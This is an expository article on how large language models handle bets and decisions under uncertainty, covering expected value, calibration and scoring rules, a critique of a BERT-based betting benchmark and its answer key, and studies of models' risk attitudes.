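# Can language models reason about bets? Probability, stakes and decisions under uncertainty in large language models

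## What a bet tests: probability, payoff and decision

In a bet, someone gains or loses something depending on how an uncertain event turns out. Deciding whether to take one requires a probability for the event, the amounts at stake, and a way of turning these into a choice. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face a less clearly defined version of this task whenever a user asks for advice about an uncertain future. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) points out that people increasingly bring life decisions to these models. Many such decisions depend on how likely an illness, a disaster or an economic outcome is.

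Psychologists have long used gambles to study how people decide. Tang and Kejriwal (2022) applied this method to language models in *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*. They asked whether a model would pick the option with the best average result, or at least avoid options that lose on average.

### Belief as a betting price

Phrases such as "fairly sure" are hard to compare. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and later the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed using bets to measure belief more exactly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes it, a person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

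In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone who is 80% sure of rain can buy, for 70p, a bet that pays £1 if it rains. They value the bet at 80p on average, so 70p is a good price. Conversely, if 80p is the most someone will pay for the bet, their degree of belief in rain is 0.8. The person must be willing to either buy or sell at the price they name, because a buyer gains by naming a low price and a seller by naming a high one. Someone who must name a price before learning which side they will take has no reason to name one that is too low or too high. De Finetti showed that prices which break the rules of probability leave a person open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

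The measure has known weaknesses. A person may refuse to bet at all, or may find a whole range of prices acceptable. A pound means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Placing the bet can change the event, since someone who has bet a large sum on getting a good night's sleep may well lie awake. Some payoffs would be worthless even if the bet were won, such as the million pounds a man in Britain would have received if the world had ended, under a bet he placed during the solar eclipse of August 1999.

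Testing language models with bets adds a difficulty, because the stakes are usually just words in a prompt. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) offered models bets in points, a design that provides no evidence that a model stands to gain from winning. They therefore set aside the question of whether a model really believes anything. Instead, they infer a single number from some of a model's answers, treat it as the model's degree of belief, and test whether it predicts the model's other answers. This modest sense of "belief" is enough for most of what bets can test.

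### Expected value and the break-even rule

The expected value of a gamble is its average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Tang and Kejriwal call it "expected gain". Suppose a bettor risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and the probability of winning is *p*. The bettor gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *a* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected value is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*.

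The bet pays on average when this is above zero, which means *pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*. Adding *pa* to both sides gives *p*(*a* + *b*) > *a*, and therefore

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The quantity on the right is the break-even probability. For a bet that risks £30 to win £20, it is 30/50, or 60%. A bettor who puts the chance of winning at 70% expects to gain 0.7 × £20 − 0.3 × £30 = £5. At 55%, the bettor expects to lose £2.50 and should decline, even though winning is more likely than losing.

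Betting on something that will probably not happen can also make sense. Smolin and Wilder used bets that gain *r* points or lose one, which break even at a probability of 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 19, a model should accept at any probability above 5%. The same arithmetic applies outside gambling. One of their tasks is to decide whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. If missing a case is 19 times as bad as testing a healthy person, the test is worth doing whenever the chance of disease exceeds 5%.

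The rule counts every pound or point as equally valuable. A person who dislikes risk may reasonably want a better bet than the rule requires. Economists describe such attitudes with utility curves.

Odds are another way of writing the break-even probability. At odds of 3 to 1, a bettor risks £1 to win £3, so the bet breaks even if the probability of winning is 1/4, or 25%. Many bookmakers instead quote decimal odds, which are the amount a winning bet returns per pound staked, including the stake. The same bet has decimal odds of 4.0, and dividing 1 by the decimal odds gives the break-even probability of 25%.

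Bookmakers' odds do not convert as directly into probabilities, because they include a margin. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 1.90 on each side of an even contest. Each side's odds imply a probability of 1/1.90, or 52.6%, and the two add up to 105.3%. The extra 5.3 points are the bookmaker's margin, and a bettor who correctly rates each side at 50% should bet on neither. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test in which models bet throughout a season of English football, used real odds with a margin of about that size.

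### How to tell a good probability from a bad one

The break-even rule is only as useful as the probability that goes into it. A single outcome rarely settles whether a probability was good, since an event with a 30% chance happens fairly often. A forecaster's probabilities can be checked over many forecasts. In an example from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events given a probability of 30% happen, and likewise for every other probability.

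Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds, and calibrated forecasts are not always useful. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on half of the 50% days, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. The table adds a timid forecaster, also from their paper, who can tell rainy days from dry ones but gives them only 75% and 25%.

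| Forecaster | Before rainy days | Before dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Timid | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Lower is better in all three score columns. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes were among days with the same forecast. It is zero if, for each forecast, it rained on all of those days or none of them. The two add up to the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. The Brier score comes from the US Weather Bureau, where *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) addressed a dispute, already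 more than fifty years old, over how to check weather forecasts.

The timid forecaster is badly calibrated but has a much better Brier score than the constant one. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise. They cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Rakesh Vohra showing that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can guarantee calibration in the long run. A language model may therefore be well calibrated with very little information about its subject. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) say in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, meaning concentrated on particular outcomes, while remaining calibrated.

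Bets show what each quality is worth. If a bet that pays £1 on rain costs 50p every day, the exact forecaster buys it before rainy days, sells it before dry ones, and makes 50p each time. The timid forecaster does the same, because its forecasts of 75% and 25% are on the correct sides of the price. The constant forecaster sees no bet worth making. If the price rises to 80p before a rainy day, the exact forecaster still buys and makes 20p, but the timid forecaster, at 75%, considers the bet overpriced, sells it and loses 20p. Poor calibration costs money when the price falls between the stated probability and the right one.

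A scoring method should also give forecasters no reason to misreport. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that the forecaster actually holds, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If a forecaster holds probability *q* and reports *x*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *q*)*x*² = (*x* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

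and this is smallest when *x* equals *q*. A forecaster who holds 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Using the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, looks just as reasonable but reverses the incentive: the honest report now has an expected score of 0.42 and the report of 100% has 0.30. Anyone scored in that way does best by exaggerating.

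*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) derives a proper scoring rule from every decision under uncertainty. The forecaster takes the action that is best if the forecast is right, and the resulting loss is the score. A single bet is one such decision, but its score is coarse. Forecasters at 65% and 95% both accept a bet that breaks even at 60%, and they win or lose the same amount, so their results don't show which forecast was higher. Measuring a probability precisely takes several bets with different break-even points.

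According to the same paper, someone who always takes the best action given calibrated forecasts could not have done better in the long run by switching to some other action every time a particular forecast came up. This holds for any payoffs within fixed limits. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, since the same result applies to someone who follows the constant forecaster.

### Two kinds of language model

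The kind of model determines how researchers present a bet and what form the output takes. Tang and Kejriwal tested BERT, an early and influential language model, and three of its relatives, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BigBird. These models learn general patterns of language from a large body of text, a stage known as pre-training. They score the possible choices in a bet instead of writing an answer. The researchers join the question to each choice in turn, and the model scores each pair without the other choices in its input. A standard formula converts each score to a number from 0 to 1, and the choice with the highest score is normally taken as the answer.

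These scores measure how strongly the model rates a piece of text as the correct answer, so a score of 0.9 for "bet on heads" does not mean that heads has a 90% chance. Because the model scores each choice separately, the scores for a set of choices also need not add up to 1.

A BERT-type model can't answer multiple-choice questions until researchers fine-tune it, which means training the pre-trained model further on a smaller set of examples with known answers. Tang and Kejriwal first fine-tuned their four models on 73,546 questions about everyday situations, after which the models answered between 77% and 85% of a separate set correctly. They could then fine-tune the models again on bets. Fine-tuning takes less compute than pre-training and often works well, but it makes results harder to interpret. If a model does well after fine-tuning on bets, researchers have to test it on bets of a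 different form to find out whether it learned to compare expected values or learned what correct answers to that style of question look like.

Generative models, which include the GPT series and today's chatbots, write their answers as text. The same model can accept a bet, name a probability or explain a decision without the experimenter fine-tuning it or supplying a list of choices. It can also write out its reasoning before it answers. The wording of that reasoning varies from run to run, and the probability varies with it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for roughly half of the variation in the answers. Because a single answer is only one sample, a careful experiment collects several.

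### Abilities that come apart

A good bettor has to estimate the probability of an event, keep that estimate consistent with estimates for related events, weigh the payoffs, choose accordingly, and decide how much to stake. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another, so each needs its own test.

Probabilities can be coherent, or consistent with one another, without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, who is perfectly coherent and almost certainly wrong. They asked 15 models for probabilities about stock returns and found that the least coherent model was about 100 times as incoherent as the most coherent one. But the models' Brier scores, which measure accuracy, all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate.

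A model can also get better at acting on its estimate without the estimate improving. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared models' actions with beliefs that the researchers decoded from the models' internal activity, over 3,194 decisions. When the models reasoned before acting, they acted more consistently on the decoded beliefs, and the average loss from acting out of line with them fell from 0.467 to 0.268. But the beliefs also became less certain, and the loss due to uncertainty about the situation rose from 0.214 to 0.314.

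Models can also fail specifically at weighing payoffs. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision to models as a probability threshold, a pair of error costs and a bet. Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet, although the arithmetic was identical. The effect was largely absent in the strongest model they show, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. A preference for caution could explain some of the difference, so it is not necessarily a mistake, but a test that used only bets would have misjudged how well the weaker models could apply a plain threshold.

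A bettor who estimates the probability and payoff correctly and chooses a favourable bet can still be ruined by staking too much. Suppose a bettor has a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet and stakes everything every time. Each bet has a positive expected value, and the average result after ten rounds is more than six times the starting money. But the bettor has money left only after winning all ten bets, which has a probability of 0.6%. Kelly staking, which sets the fraction of the bankroll to bet so as to maximise long-run growth, avoids this kind of ruin when the probability estimates are right. Those estimates are often wrong, and Grady and colleagues warn that a forecaster who is more accurate than the betting public on average can still go broke by overestimating the advantage on a few bets.

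## The coin, dice and card experiments

Tang and Kejriwal released a preprint of their study in October 2022, and *Royal Society Open Science* published a revised version in March 2023. They gave language models bets with even odds where one outcome was worth far more than the other. People find such bets easy. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, but their theory still predicts that an ordinary person will take an even bet when the gain is much larger than the loss.

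The four models, BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BigBird, date from 2018 to 2020. The researchers chose them because companies had already built models of this kind into products such as Google's search engine. The results are weak evidence about later models that can write out a calculation before answering. The design is still worth examining, because comparing the scores with what a model could get by always giving the same answer changes what they mean.

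### The questions

The researchers listed valuable items and cheap ones that any ordinary person could tell apart. They used 15 of each for training, including a helicopter, a hotel, a cookie and a newspaper. They used five more of each, the development items, to decide when to stop training. They kept the last five of each out of training and used them for the final tests. The valuable test items were a car, a house, a diamond, an aeroplane and a computer, and the cheap ones were a pen, paper, water, a slipper and a sock.

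A model that ranks a pen as more valuable than a car could bet sensibly by that ranking and still appear irrational, so the researchers started with "value questions" in four wordings. Two wordings offered statements to choose from, such as "car is more expensive than pen", the reverse, and a statement that the two have the same value. The other two named both items and asked which was more expensive or more valuable.

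The next questions were about bets. In a typical coin question, the speaker wins a car if the coin comes up heads and loses a pen if it comes up tails. The model must choose between betting on heads, betting on tails and not betting, with the aim of maximising expected gains. Even and odd numbers replace heads and tails in the dice version, and red and black replace them in the card version. Each side has a probability of one half, so all three versions are the same bet in different words.

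Every pair of items appears in four versions, because the speaker can win either item and lose the other, and the question can mention the winning side first or second. The 25 pairs of test items give 100 test questions in each format, and the training items give 900. In half of the questions the bet is favourable, meaning that the speaker could win something valuable or lose something cheap. In the other half the items are swapped, which makes the bet unfavourable.

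The researchers first tested models trained only on general questions about everyday situations, not on values or bets. They then tested copies fine-tuned on value questions, to find out whether knowing what things are worth was enough. Finally, they fine-tuned other copies on bets in a single format until each reached 90% on the development questions, and tested each one on all three formats.

### The answer key

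The questions never mention a stake, although people who bet normally put one up. The researchers left it out because some language models handled numbers badly, and they did not want to mistake poor arithmetic for poor judgement. To work out the right answers, they assumed a stake *X* with *L* ≤ *X* ≤ (*H* − *L*)/2, where *L* is the value of the cheap item and *H* is the value of the valuable one.

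Suppose the car is worth 1,000, the pen 10 and the stake 100. In the preprint's appendix, Tang and Kejriwal calculate the expected value of each choice on the assumption that the speaker wins or loses an item only after betting on the side that comes up. Someone who bets on heads then gains the car if the coin lands heads, and loses the stake if it lands tails:

0.5(*H* − *X*) = 0.5(1,000 − 100) = 450.

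Someone who bets on tails loses the pen if the coin lands tails, and loses the stake if it lands heads:

0.5(−*L* − *X*) = 0.5(−10 − 100) = −55.

Declining is worth zero, so heads is the only right answer. The bet is also very favorable, because risking 100 to win 1,000 breaks even at a win probability of about 9%, and the coin gives a 50% chance.

In the main text, however, the researchers state a different rule. Whichever side comes up, the speaker wins or loses the item that goes with it, unless they declined to bet. Picking a side affects only the stake, which comes back if the pick was right. A bettor on either side therefore has an even chance of winning the car, and if the car does not come, the pen goes. The bettor also has an even chance of losing the stake. Heads and tails are worth the same amount:

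0.5(*H* − *L* − *X*) = 0.5(1,000 − 10 − 100) = 445.

The table gives the expected value of every choice under both rules.

| Bet | Choice | Rule in the appendix | Rule in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable: win the car or lose the pen | Bet on the side that wins the car | 450 | 445 |
| | Bet on the side that loses the pen | −55 | 445 |
| | Do not bet | 0 | 0 |
| Unfavourable: win the pen or lose the car | Bet on the side that wins the pen | −45 | −545 |
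| | Bet on the side that loses the car | −550 | −545 |
| | Do not bet | 0 | 0 |

In the published version, Tang and Kejriwal keep the main-text rule and still say that every question has exactly one best answer. Their discussion treats the side that wins the valuable item as that answer, but under their stated rule the other side is just as good. This affects all the favourable bets, which are half of the benchmark, so a model that lost marks there for choosing the side that loses the pen may have made no mistake. The unfavourable bets are not affected, since declining is best under both rules.

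The wording of the questions does not settle this, because it includes neither the stake nor either rule. Someone who reads it literally would probably assume that the coin alone decides whether the speaker wins the car, which is closer to the main text than to the appendix.

### Knowing what things are worth

Before fine-tuning on value questions, scores ranged from 0% to 68% across models and wordings. Only four of the 16 combinations of model and wording beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin. After fine-tuning, every score was between 92% and 100% on items not used in training. The researchers think it unlikely that so little training taught the models what a diamond is worth. They believe it taught the models the question format, which brought out what they had already learned from ordinary text.

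The scores on the two wordings that ask for an item are weaker evidence than the others, because a simple classifier that ignores word order scored 100% on those two wordings. The researchers built it for comparison using FastText, an older method that turns words into lists of numbers, and averaged the numbers for all the words in a question and answer. It scored only 28% and 32% on the two wordings that offer statements. The researchers suggest that it exploited repetition, since the right answer repeats the name of the valuable item. But the wrong answer repeats the name of the cheap item in the same way, so the classifier must also have picked up some difference between the words for expensive things and the words for cheap ones.

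The wordings that ask for an item contain another clue, since they always name the valuable item first. A model that attends to word order could score 100% by repeating the first item. The statements are a harder test, because "car is more expensive than pen" and its reverse use the same words. The fine-tuned models scored at least 92% on them, which is good evidence that they could rank the items.

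For the bets, however, the researchers used only the copies they had fine-tuned to pick the more valuable of two items, which was one of the easier wordings.

### Betting without practice

Without any training on bets, the models scored only 25% to 52%, and fine-tuning on value questions made no consistent difference. It raised BERT's score on dice questions from 25% to 52% but lowered RoBERTa's from 47% to 25%.

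Some of these mistakes might have come from odd preferences. If a model rates a pen above an aeroplane, a bet that could win the pen and lose the aeroplane is good by its own standards. In the preprint, Tang and Kejriwal therefore introduced *belief conditioned accuracy*, which scores a model's bets against its own answers to the value questions. "Belief" here means the model's view of which item is worth more, not a probability.

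The new measure did not raise the models' scores. Models without training on value questions averaged about 38% on it and about 40% on ordinary accuracy. For models with that training, the two scores were identical, because these models ranked the items in every test pair as the researchers did. The researchers expected the measures to diverge if the items were closer in value, such as a silver ring and a platinum one.

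The highest score on either measure was 53%, for DeBERTa's belief conditioned accuracy on coin questions. The published version omits belief conditioned accuracy but still gives 53% as the best performance, although the highest score in its table is 52%.

### What a model can score without weighing the bet

The researchers compared these scores with 33%, the score expected from guessing at random among three answers. This baseline is too low because the right answer is "do not bet" in half of the questions and each side in a quarter of them. A model that always declines scores 50%, and one that always bets on heads scores 25%.

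In the published version, Tang and Kejriwal trained their FastText classifier on bets. It declined every bet and scored 50% in all nine combinations of training and test format.

Language models that had not been trained on bets also scored 25% and 50% repeatedly, with five of their 24 accuracy scores at exactly 25% and four at exactly 50%. Fourteen of the 24 scores beat chance on the researchers' significance test, but a program that always declined would have passed the same test. Even the best score, 52%, is indistinguishable from 50% with only 100 questions. The models therefore gave no sign of weighing the bets, which is a more negative result than the comparison with 33% suggests.

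A model can score much better if it can tell favourable bets from unfavourable ones, even if it does not know which side to back. It scores 50% by declining every unfavourable bet. It then guesses a side in the favourable ones and gets half of them right, which adds 25%, for a total of 75%.

The choice of marking rule also affects the scores here. The table shows what each strategy would have scored if the researchers had used the rule in their main text, under which either side is correct when the bet is favourable.

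| Strategy | Score with the appendix's rule | Score with the main text's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 50% | 50% |
| Always bet on the same side | 25% | 50% |
| Choose at random among the three answers | 33% | 50% |
| Decline unfavourable bets and guess a side in favourable ones | 75% | 100% |

### Betting after practice

Fine-tuning on bets changed the results substantially. Scores on new items averaged 96% when the test used the same format as the training, but 72% when the format changed. The researchers report this as a drop of about 25%, which was uneven, as the table shows.

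| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Cards | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Cards | Coins | 76% | 75% | 88% | 56% |
| Cards | Dice | 77% | 75% | 93% | 67% |
| Coins | Cards | 82% | 72% | 95% | 59% |
| Coins | Coins | 100% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Coins | Dice | 50% | 42% | 67% | 97% |
| Dice | Cards | 83% | 73% | 58% | 63% |
| Dice | Coins | 69% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
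| Dice | Dice | 99% | 96% | 85% | 91% |

Many of the scores on a new format are close to 75%. The pattern is clearer when the test reuses the training items, because it then has 900 questions and chance affects the scores less. Of the 24 scores on a new format from these tests, nine round to 75% and two round to 50%. One would expect these scores if several models had learned to recognise an unfavourable bet in any format, but could not match a favourable bet to the correct side when red and black replaced heads and tails.

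This explanation is based on a calculation from the experimental design, and it fits the data but doesn't prove the cause. A model that always found the right side of a favourable bet but declined only half of the unfavourable ones would also score 75%. The questions and the original models are public, so anyone could repeat the training and count which answers the models choose.

Tang and Kejriwal found that the models did better on unfavourable bets than on favourable ones, and that more of their skill on unfavourable bets carried over to new formats. They suggest that the models may have overfitted, learning from the training examples to answer "do not bet" whenever they recognised this type of question. This shortcut does not work for favourable bets, where the right side to bet on changes from question to question.

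Some results don't fit that simple explanation. BigBird scored 97% on dice after training on coins, so it had learned something that did not depend on the word "heads". But after training on dice, it scored only 50% on coins, the same as if it had declined every bet. DeBERTa scored 95% on cards after training on coins, but only 58% after training on dice. A model that had learned to compare expected values should do well whichever game it was trained on. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuned copy of the model, so another training run might have given a different result.

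The researchers wrote in the preprint's abstract that a model is "only able to 'think in bets'" after fine-tuning on bets with the same structure. They dropped "only" from the published version, which was sensible given results like BigBird's.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model compares expected values. A model could answer every question correctly by checking whether the item the speaker could win is valuable, then betting on the side that wins it if so and declining if not. This rule requires no probabilities, because every probability is one half, and no arithmetic, because the items differ so much in value. The researchers acknowledge both limits and recommend that later work use bets with unequal odds and a finer range of values.

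### Giving credit for a reasonable answer

Because an answer can be sensible without being the best, the researchers also evaluated the models with a threshold method. They accepted every choice that scored above a cutoff, instead of only the highest-scoring one, and tuned the cutoff on the development questions. A model could then select one answer, several or none. Selecting both sides of the coin counted as splitting the stake between them, and selecting a side together with "do not bet" counted as a contradiction.

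They marked these selections by three standards. The strict standard accepts only the best selection. The "positive gain" standard accepts any selection that makes money on average, and excludes the unfavourable bets, where no selection does. The "non-negative gain" standard accepts any selection that does not lose money on average. Choosing at random among the eight possible selections would score 12.5%, 25% and 25% respectively.

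This test was harder, and without training on bets, most scores were zero. Even after training on dice bets, DeBERTa scored only 40% on dice by the strict standard. On formats the models had not been trained on, strict scores fell by more than 40% on average.

The models did better by the non-negative standard, and Tang and Kejriwal conclude that they are more rational when they only have to avoid a losing bet. But the models may have done better by declining bets, which takes no skill at judging them. Declining always has an expected value of zero, so a model that declines every bet scores 100% by the non-negative standard, 50% by the strict one and 0% by the positive gain one. BERT came close to this pattern when it was trained on cards and tested on coins, scoring near zero for positive gain but significantly better than chance by the other two standards.

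### The pilot with ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the researchers had a model that could explain its answers. *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2023) describes a handful of conversations with it. Tang and Kejriwal calculated no statistics for these conversations and did not reword their questions to provoke mistakes.

ChatGPT failed the simplest bet, a coin toss that wins a watch on heads and loses an egg on tails. It had already agreed that a watch usually costs more than an egg. But it put the expected gain from betting on heads at zero because winning the watch was as likely as losing the egg, which compares the probabilities and ignores the values. It also advised against betting on tails and recommended not betting at all.

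The researchers also offered ChatGPT a choice between that bet and its reverse, which wins an egg or loses a watch. ChatGPT called the two equally good. When the researchers replaced the watch with $100 and the egg with $1, it correctly calculated that the bets were worth $49.50 and −$49.50. It also chose correctly between the watch and egg bets once the researchers said which item they preferred, even when they said they preferred the egg.

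These answers suggest that ChatGPT could do the arithmetic but didn't reliably supply the values itself. In the earlier study, the researchers had left numbers out of the questions to help models that were bad at arithmetic, but ChatGPT did better when the questions included numbers.

ChatGPT could handle harder arithmetic. One bet offered an even chance of winning $1,000 and otherwise led to a second bet, with an even chance of winning or losing $100. The alternative was an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $300. ChatGPT correctly valued the first bet at $500 and the alternative at $350. In another bet, the player rolled a die and won a watch on a one but lost an egg on any other number. ChatGPT got the probabilities right and gave partly correct advice, but it claimed in its reasoning that giving away the egg had the higher expected value.

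The researchers also tested principles of consistent choice, some from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Under one principle, independence, someone who prefers a watch to an egg should also prefer an even chance of a watch or a computer to an even chance of an egg or a computer. ChatGPT applied this principle correctly.

ChatGPT failed on transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The researchers stated the first two preferences and asked about the third. ChatGPT answered that they had no preference, because both bets included a 50% chance of a computer. It also failed on the statistician Leonard Savage's "sure thing" principle. Bets A and B each included a 30% chance of an egg, and the researchers said they preferred A. Replacing the egg with a diamond in both bets should leave that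 preference unchanged, but ChatGPT said the preference would depend on how much the researchers valued diamonds.

These few conversations show that ChatGPT could make these mistakes, but not how often it made them. The researchers called its answers unpredictable, since it got some complicated bets right after failing simpler ones.

### What readers heard

The main experiments tested four older models that can't hold a conversation, but news coverage presented the work mainly as a finding about ChatGPT. Kejriwal described it for general readers in The Conversation, under a headline that warned against betting with ChatGPT. The website Inverse republished the article as *Sorry, ChatGPT Probably Can't Make You Better at Gambling*. The article itself attributes the coin results to "models like BERT" and mentions ChatGPT only briefly, as the subject of later case studies.

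The article's example is also misleading. Someone wins a diamond on heads and loses a car on tails, and Kejriwal gives heads as the correct answer. The study never paired two valuable items. If the coin alone decides the outcome, as in the main text, a person whose car is worth more than the diamond should refuse to play.

USC Viterbi's news article *Putting the Rational Thinking Skills of Language Models to the Test* (2023) opens with ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot, then describes the experiments on BERT and related models without naming those models. It cites Kejriwal for scores of 80% to 90% on new items and a drop of 15% to 20% on new formats. The paper's figures are higher, typically above 95% and about 25%. The article also describes the valuable item as always on heads and the cheap one as always on tails, but the researchers varied this so that a model could not succeed by always choosing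 heads.

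## Choosing between gambles with stated odds

Tang and Kejriwal's bets had obvious answers because one item was worth far more than the other. When the amounts are closer, sensible people can disagree. Suppose someone can choose between $45 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. The odds are known, so the choice depends only on how the person weighs the payoffs. The gamble has the higher expected value, $50, but many people would take the $45.

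### Why refusing the better average can be reasonable

Economists explain this choice with a utility curve, which shows how much a person values each amount of money. In expected utility theory, people choose the option with the highest average utility, which may not have the highest average payout. If the curve flattens as the amounts grow, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and the person is risk-averse.

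Suppose the utility of an amount is its square root. The sure $45 then has a utility of √45, or about 6.7. The gamble has a utility of

0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5.

Since √25 is also 5, this person finds the gamble exactly as good as a sure $25, so taking the $45 makes sense. The $25 is called the gamble's certainty equivalent. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about expected value, it would be $50.

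Refusing the option with the higher expected value is therefore not irrational in itself. But the argument is stronger for large sums than for small ones. If the same person has $10,000 in savings and applies the square root to their total wealth, the certainty equivalent rises to $49.94, and they should gamble.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose. It measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, use a version with three parameters. A gain of *x* has the value *x*^σ, and a loss of the same size has the value −λ*x*^σ. A probability *p* counts as

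*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

A σ below 1 flattens the curve, as in the square-root example. A λ above 1 means losses count for more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. A γ below 1 means people give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones.

For comparison with people, the researchers cite values from a study in Vietnam: 0.67 for σ, 2.63 for λ and 0.685 for γ. A person with these values treats a 5% chance as if it were about 11%, and a 95% chance as if it were about 85%. They would risk losing $50 on a coin toss only if they could win at least about $212.

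The same values make people cautious about gains and bold about losses. A 50% chance of winning $100 is worth a sure gain of about $31, so the person takes a sure $45 instead. A 50% chance of losing $100 is as bad as a sure loss of about $31. If the person is first given $100 and must then either give back $55 or take a 50% chance of losing it all, the possible results are still a sure $45 or an even chance of $100 or nothing. But this time the person gambles, because a sure loss of $55 seems worse than the gamble.

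This reversal is a framing effect. It is harder to defend than risk aversion because no single utility curve over the final amounts is consistent with both choices.

### Gambles described in numbers

In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* (2023), cognitive scientists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz asked GPT-3, an early generative model, to choose between gambles. GPT-3 made decent choices and showed some of the biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people. In other tasks, small changes in wording made its answers much worse.

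Many newer models follow expected value closely. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with gains and losses of up to £12. Five of them, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. The older GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time when it had the lower expected value. When the expected values were equal, most models usually chose the sure amount.

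The models showed little loss aversion, with estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranging from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in people. Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each outcome would feel. When rating outcomes one at a time, most models rated gains as stronger than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. The models' choices showed little of this difference, so their ratings of feelings are poor predictors of how they will bet.

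A fitted utility curve is useful only if it predicts the model's choices. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted many kinds of utility curve to the choices of six small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best curve predicted 94% of new choices by a Llama model trained to follow instructions, but only 60% of those by a reasoning model. The researchers also gave the models a 13-question test of risk tolerance that financial planners use. An instruction-trained Qwen model scored 23 with a neutral prompt, 45 with a prompt that encouraged risk-taking and 16 with one that encouraged caution.

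Prospect theory also fits some models badly. Wang, Lin and colleagues presented each of 35 pairs of lotteries from the Vietnamese study to seven models 256 times. By the researchers' own criteria, the theory failed for two models. For the other five, λ ranged from 0.01, which would mean almost no concern about losses, to 4. Five of the seven were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers wanted quick, intuitive answers, so they turned off reasoning or told the models not to calculate expected values. The results are therefore weak evidence about models that are free to calculate.

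Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also studied immediate responses. They described pairs of investment portfolios by their average return μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the returns vary. Each of twelve models had to answer with a single token, a word or part of a word. The researchers then fitted the utility

*V* = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

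where a β above zero means risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

A difference of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose one portfolio returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 30%, and another returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. With Qwen's β, the portfolios score 6.9 and 4.6, so the riskier one ranks higher. With Ministral's, they score −1.4 and 3.6, so the safer one ranks higher.

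Developers can change this attitude by fine-tuning. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and on new choices they measured values of 0.00009 and 0.0046, respectively.

### When only the presentation changes

A risk attitude shouldn't depend on the order of the options or the layout of the question. Buchanan and Foster found that no model preferred a portfolio with lower return and higher risk. But when the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models strongly favoured the one in a particular position instead of choosing each about half the time.

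That does no harm when the portfolios are the same, but position also affected choices between different portfolios. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, the seven open models still chose the same position in 14% of the pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of the pairs designed to be about equally attractive. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals also changed how strongly the models preferred one original over the other.

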